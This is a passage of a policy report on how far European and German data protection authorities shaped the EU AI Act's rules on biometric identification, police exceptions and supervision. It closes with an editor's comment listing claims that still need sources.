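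That was generous, because even rare real-time searches need permanent equipment, and Meyer-Cabri did not yet have the full text. At the same meeting, Thomas Jarzombek of the opposition Christian Democrats complained that the agreement would create an infrastructure for biometric identification.

The government also differed from Kelber on foundation models. A Social Democratic member, Parsa Marvi, recalled that Germany, France and Italy had initially wanted to exclude these models from the Act. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at the economics ministry, replied that Germany had never opposed regulating them, but had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. In May, Kelber had asked for binding responsibilities and sanctions, without exempting smaller models.

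### An adviser without a vote

Before the government votes in the Council, the German ministries agree on a common position. Kelber's office, the BfDI, could comment during this coordination, but the ministers made the decision and had to answer to parliament for it. In its report for 2022, the office described the coordination as one of its two ways of following EU legislation, along with the work of the EDPB. The economics and justice ministries explained the AI Act negotiations to the Bundestag committee.

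Kelber supervised the ministries and the federal police, so they could not be allowed to give him orders. He could not direct their votes either, because that would have made him part of the government he was supposed to check. His independence left him free to argue in the EDPB for a ban that his own government did not fully support.

How much Kelber's advice counted depended on the ministries. According to his BfDI report for 2021, his comments on a telecommunications law helped stop some plans for providers to collect more personal data and pass it to the security authorities. But the report also describes less encouraging cases. For example, he received a draft regulation on vaccinations on 22 March 2021 and had to comment by 25 March. At the end of his term, he complained that ministries did not use his office's confidential advice on their projects, which could have stopped some "crazy"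 ideas early without embarrassing anyone, as heise online put it.

Kelber wrote in his reports for 2022 and 2023 that he was following the AI Act negotiations at national and European level. In these entries, he did not describe what he told the ministries or whether they changed anything as a result. The government shared his opposition to real-time identification, but the coalition parties had already promised to protect anonymity in public places, so this is not evidence that he persuaded them.

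## How far the final Act followed the authorities

Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time identification in the trilogue of December 2023. A month earlier it had been seriously considering limited real-time use in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, which relayed a Euractiv report. The December deal was much like that trade-off. It gave the police exceptions, although some lawmakers had argued for a complete ban. The bans agreed at the same time included some kinds of biometric categorisation and the use of online images to build face recognition databases, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources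 Online. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

### The demands and the results

The table compares the authorities' demands with the regulation, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces. The last demand comes from the EDPS's October 2023 opinion, and the others come from the 2021 joint opinion.

| Demand | Adopted rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No real-time identification in public places by police | Article 5(1)(h) prohibits it, with three exceptions | Partly met |
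| No post identification | Article 26(10) allows it under conditions | Rejected |
| The same ban for companies | No ban in the AI Act; the GDPR still applies | Rejected |
| No large-scale identification online | Article 5(1)(e) bans only untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Partly met |
| No biometric categorisation | Article 5(1)(g) bans it for listed traits, with a carve-out for police | Partly met |
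| No emotion recognition outside health and research | Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education | Partly met |
| No individual crime prediction | Article 5(1)(d) bans it if based solely on profiling or personality | Partly met |
| No social scoring by anyone | Article 5(1)(c) covers companies too, but only some scores | Partly met |
| Outside checks for all high-risk systems | Article 43 requires them for some biometric systems | Partly met |
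| An AI board free of political influence | Articles 65 and 66: a member state chairs it and it can act on its own initiative, but governments choose its members | Partly met |
| Data protection authorities as national AI supervisors | Article 74(8): for police, migration and justice, they or an equally independent body | Partly met |
| No exclusion for international police cooperation | Article 2(4) keeps the exclusion but requires adequate safeguards | Partly met |
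| A right to complain | Article 85 | Met |

The authorities got most of what they wanted on social scoring, because the ban now applies to companies. However, it still covers only scores built up over "a certain period of time", a phrase they had criticised, and only if the scores lead to unfair treatment, meaning treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A bank, for example, can still score a borrower's payment history to decide on a loan.

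The authorities got much less on emotion recognition. The ban protects employees and students, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but it does not cover the police. Police could therefore still use an AI lie detector in an interview, although the German government had wanted to ban that too.

The Act bans crime prediction only when it is based "solely" on a personality profile, so systems that add other evidence may fall outside the ban. It also exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. That exemption is sensible for investigating a crime that has already happened. But the authorities had objected to computers classifying people by their future conduct at all, and a system that adds a few facts to a profile still does this.

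The ban on biometric categorisation lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It omits gender, which the authorities had named. The ban does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, the law enforcement wording exempts the police from the ban entirely.

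Whether a biometric system needs an outside check depends on technical standards. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a company that has fully applied the official standards may check its system itself. If no such standards or equivalent specifications exist, an outside body must check it. For systems meant for the police, that body is the supervisor under Article 74(8), which may be a data protection authority. Companies check most other stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring. Europe's standards bodies are running late, so biometric systems may at first face more outside checks than the lawmakers expected.

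The EDPS had also asked for a vote on the management board of the new AI Office. It did not get one, because the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission.

### The police exceptions as adopted

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police, and anyone acting for them, from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

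1. a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack that is a genuine present or foreseeable threat;
3. the localisation or identification of a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

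The final exceptions are close to what the Spanish Presidency had offered in November 2023. Annex II has 16 entries, up from 13 in the offer, and missing persons are back in the first exception. The Council's additions on health and critical infrastructure are gone. So are fraud and corruption, which the Commission's draft had included through the arrest warrant list. The third exception also allows searches for the purpose of "executing a criminal penalty", as the Council had wanted.

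A member state must pass a law before its police can use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The law must specify which objectives and offences qualify, and the state must send it to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they may register it later.

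Each use then needs permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for an "express and specific authorisation" each time, which excludes a standing permit for a station. The court must limit the use to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, half the time the Presidency had proposed. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. No decision with an adverse legal effect on someone may rest on the system's output alone.

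The police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority of each use. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes its own annual report. This is better for the data protection authorities than the Presidency's offer, since they learn of individual uses directly. But the notice leaves out sensitive operational data, so they may learn little about a particular search.

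Article 5(2) allows the police to use the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The cameras still have to scan everyone else to find that person, so the authorities' objection about bystanders applies to the adopted text as much as to the draft.

The much shorter list of offences weakens their prediction of near-continuous use, but Annex II still includes drug trafficking and armed robbery, and a large city always has suspects in such cases. A judge must consider the consequences for everyone concerned. This could include considering how many searches are already running at the same station, but Article 5 does not expressly require it.

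The Act lets member states be stricter. If a member state passes no law allowing real-time use, the full prohibition applies to its police, and Article 5(5) permits "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification generally. Germany could therefore still ban real-time police use domestically, although it failed to obtain an EU-wide ban.

### The looser rule for recordings

The adopted rule on post-remote biometric identification, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is much looser than Parliament's version and even further from the ban the authorities wanted.

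| | Real-time (Article 5) | Post (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Permission | In advance; within 24 hours in an emergency | In advance or within 48 hours, without any need for an emergency |
| Who gives it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
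| Use without permission | Only until the emergency deadline | First identification of a potential suspect |
| Data protection authority receives | Notice of each use | Annual reports, and the police file on request |

The exception for a first identification matters most. If a camera records a stranger hitting someone on a platform, the police can compare the attacker's face with their database without permission, provided the search rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. They need permission if they already know who the suspect is and want to look for that person in recordings from other places. Most of the searches that German investigators run in the central police system are probably first identifications, so the requirement would rarely apply to them.

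The exception is defensible because it covers the narrow kind of search that the joint opinion did not address. The requirement applies where searching recordings is more like surveillance, since following a known person through a city's cameras means scanning many other people.

Political protests are a harder case. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted use without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. Police could not lawfully run a whole demonstration through the system just to learn who came. But if one demonstrator threw a bottle, that would create the link, and the police could search the recording for that person. *Recital 95*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the search should be limited in place and time and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Whether this protects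 the other demonstrators depends on what the police do with faces that do not match.

The rule on post identification was still in dispute in January 2024, after the political agreement. Parliament's press release of 9 December 2023 had described it as limited to people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the final text requires only "a criminal offence". Negotiators settled the technical details at the beginning of February, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Member states may pass stricter laws here too.

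The Act also kept the vague line between real-time and post identification that the authorities had criticised. Because the rules for the two are so different, where that line falls matters more to police forces than it did under the Commission's draft.

### Supervision and the dispute in Germany

The authorities came closest to a clear success on supervision of the police. The Commission's draft would have let governments choose between the data protection authorities and the bodies that already supervised the police or immigration services. Under Article 74 of the final Act, governments can still choose another body, but it must meet the same conditions as a data protection authority under Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which require complete independence, including freedom from government instructions. The rule covers high-risk AI for police, border control, migration,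 justice and democratic processes. In other fields, such as hiring and education, governments can choose a different authority.

In Statement 3/2024, adopted in July 2024, the EDPB recommended that governments appoint its members, the data protection authorities, as market surveillance authorities for the fields in Article 74(8), and consider them for other high-risk systems that affect people's rights.

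The German government's 2025 draft law instead made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy, post and railways, the main market surveillance authority. It planned an independent chamber within that agency for the sensitive fields. The data protection authorities objected that this work should be theirs.

Article 74(8) expressly permits a body other than the data protection authorities, so it does not settle the dispute in their favour. The chamber would, however, have to be as independent as they are. A regulator that takes instructions from a ministry would not be, but a chamber with protected members and its own staff might be. The data protection authorities have the better practical argument. They already supervise the police's use of personal data, so with a separate chamber, two bodies would examine the same camera system and possibly reach different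 results.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act. It leaves the wording of Article 74(8) unchanged but gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company develops both the model and the system. Exceptions include systems that the police themselves provide, but apparently not systems that a company builds on its own model and sells to the police. In that case, the AI Office would supervise the company, and the national authority would supervise only the police. The data protection authorities had wanted independent supervision, and the Commission is not independent in the sense they meant.

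### The evidence of influence

The timing is consistent with the authorities having influenced the negotiations. Their joint opinion came out in June 2021. Later that year, the Council extended the ban on social scoring to private actors, as the authorities had asked. Parliament's position of June 2023 then moved the text much closer to the joint opinion.

But others had asked for the same things, some of them earlier. In February 2021, four months before the opinion, a coalition of civil rights groups called Reclaim Your Face began collecting signatures for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In a resolution of 6 October 2021, Parliament called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. The resolution followed the opinion, but it came from a separate report on AI in criminal law that members had started well before the opinion. A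 member who voted for the ban in 2023 could have taken the idea from any of these.

The formal record does not help to separate them. The AI Act's recitals note that the EDPB and the EDPS were consulted and delivered their opinion, and the 2026 amendment has a similar sentence about a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. These sentences record a step in the procedure and would be the same if the lawmakers had ignored the opinions. A citation in a member's amendment would be better evidence, because it would show that the member had used the opinion. A negotiator's account of a vote or concession that the opinion changed would be stronger still.

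The change to Article 74(8) is the parallel that most suggests the authorities had influence. They had argued that the treaty's data protection article requires independent control, and the lawmakers replaced the weaker alternative in the draft with one that requires it. But the treaty binds the lawmakers in any case, and their own lawyers could have raised the point.

The police exceptions more likely came from the bargaining between Parliament and the governments than from the authorities. The adopted text follows the Presidency's note of November 2023 in most details, whereas the joint opinion had rejected police use altogether and so proposed no conditions for it. If the authorities influenced this part, they probably did so indirectly, by strengthening Parliament's bargaining position.

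### The rules in practice

The prohibition and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rule on post identification was due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use by December 2027 into line, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. A police force with an existing face recognition system may therefore not need permission under Article 26(10) until 2030, nine years after the authorities asked for a ban, though the Law Enforcement Directive applies in the meantime.

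The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. It did not change the police exceptions. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most governments had seen no reason to revise the list of prohibited practices. They said they had too little practical experience to judge it, and in May 2026 they were still designating the authorities that would enforce it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that nobody had announced any enforcement action a year after the prohibitions took effect.

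The German state of Hesse changed its police law to permit live face recognition, and police in Frankfurt have used it in the district around the main station since summer 2025. The Hessian data protection authority dealt with the project in a prior consultation, a procedure that requires the police to submit risky processing to their supervisory authority before they begin. The authority could therefore object before the cameras started scanning. It could not have done so if it had learned of the system only from the notices under Article 5.

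The Frankfurt case supports Kelber's point that adding AI to existing cameras takes little effort, since the police already had video surveillance in the district. Federal ministers had argued in Brussels against real-time identification, but that did not keep it out of Germany, because the states write most police law and one of them used the exception.

The authorities' main prediction was near-continuous use, while the governments' was rare, targeted searches. Permanent equipment is compatible with both, so testing them would require knowing how many hours a year the cameras search for someone and how many faces they scan. Article 5(6) requires the annual reports to state how many requests the courts decided and with what result. Even complete reports might not answer the question, because a single approval could cover two hours at one entrance or several weeks across a whole district.

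<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the report: the pages supplied for this section did not cover several items in the remit. These statements rest on general knowledge or the remit's own wording and need a source before publication: the Frankfurt deployment, the Hessian police law and the prior consultation; EDPB Statement 3/2024; the German draft law of 2025 and the objections to it; Parliament's press release of 9 December 2023 and the January 2024 dispute; Reclaim Your Face and the resolution of 6 October 2021; the AI Act's consultation recital; the draft's wording on supervisors; Articles 65, 66 and 85; Annex II; Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Not covered for lack of a source: the BfDI's evidence of March 2026, the current state of the German law, the outcome of the Hessian consultation, and citations of the joint opinion or negotiators' accounts (not searched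 for, so the text does not claim that none exist). -->
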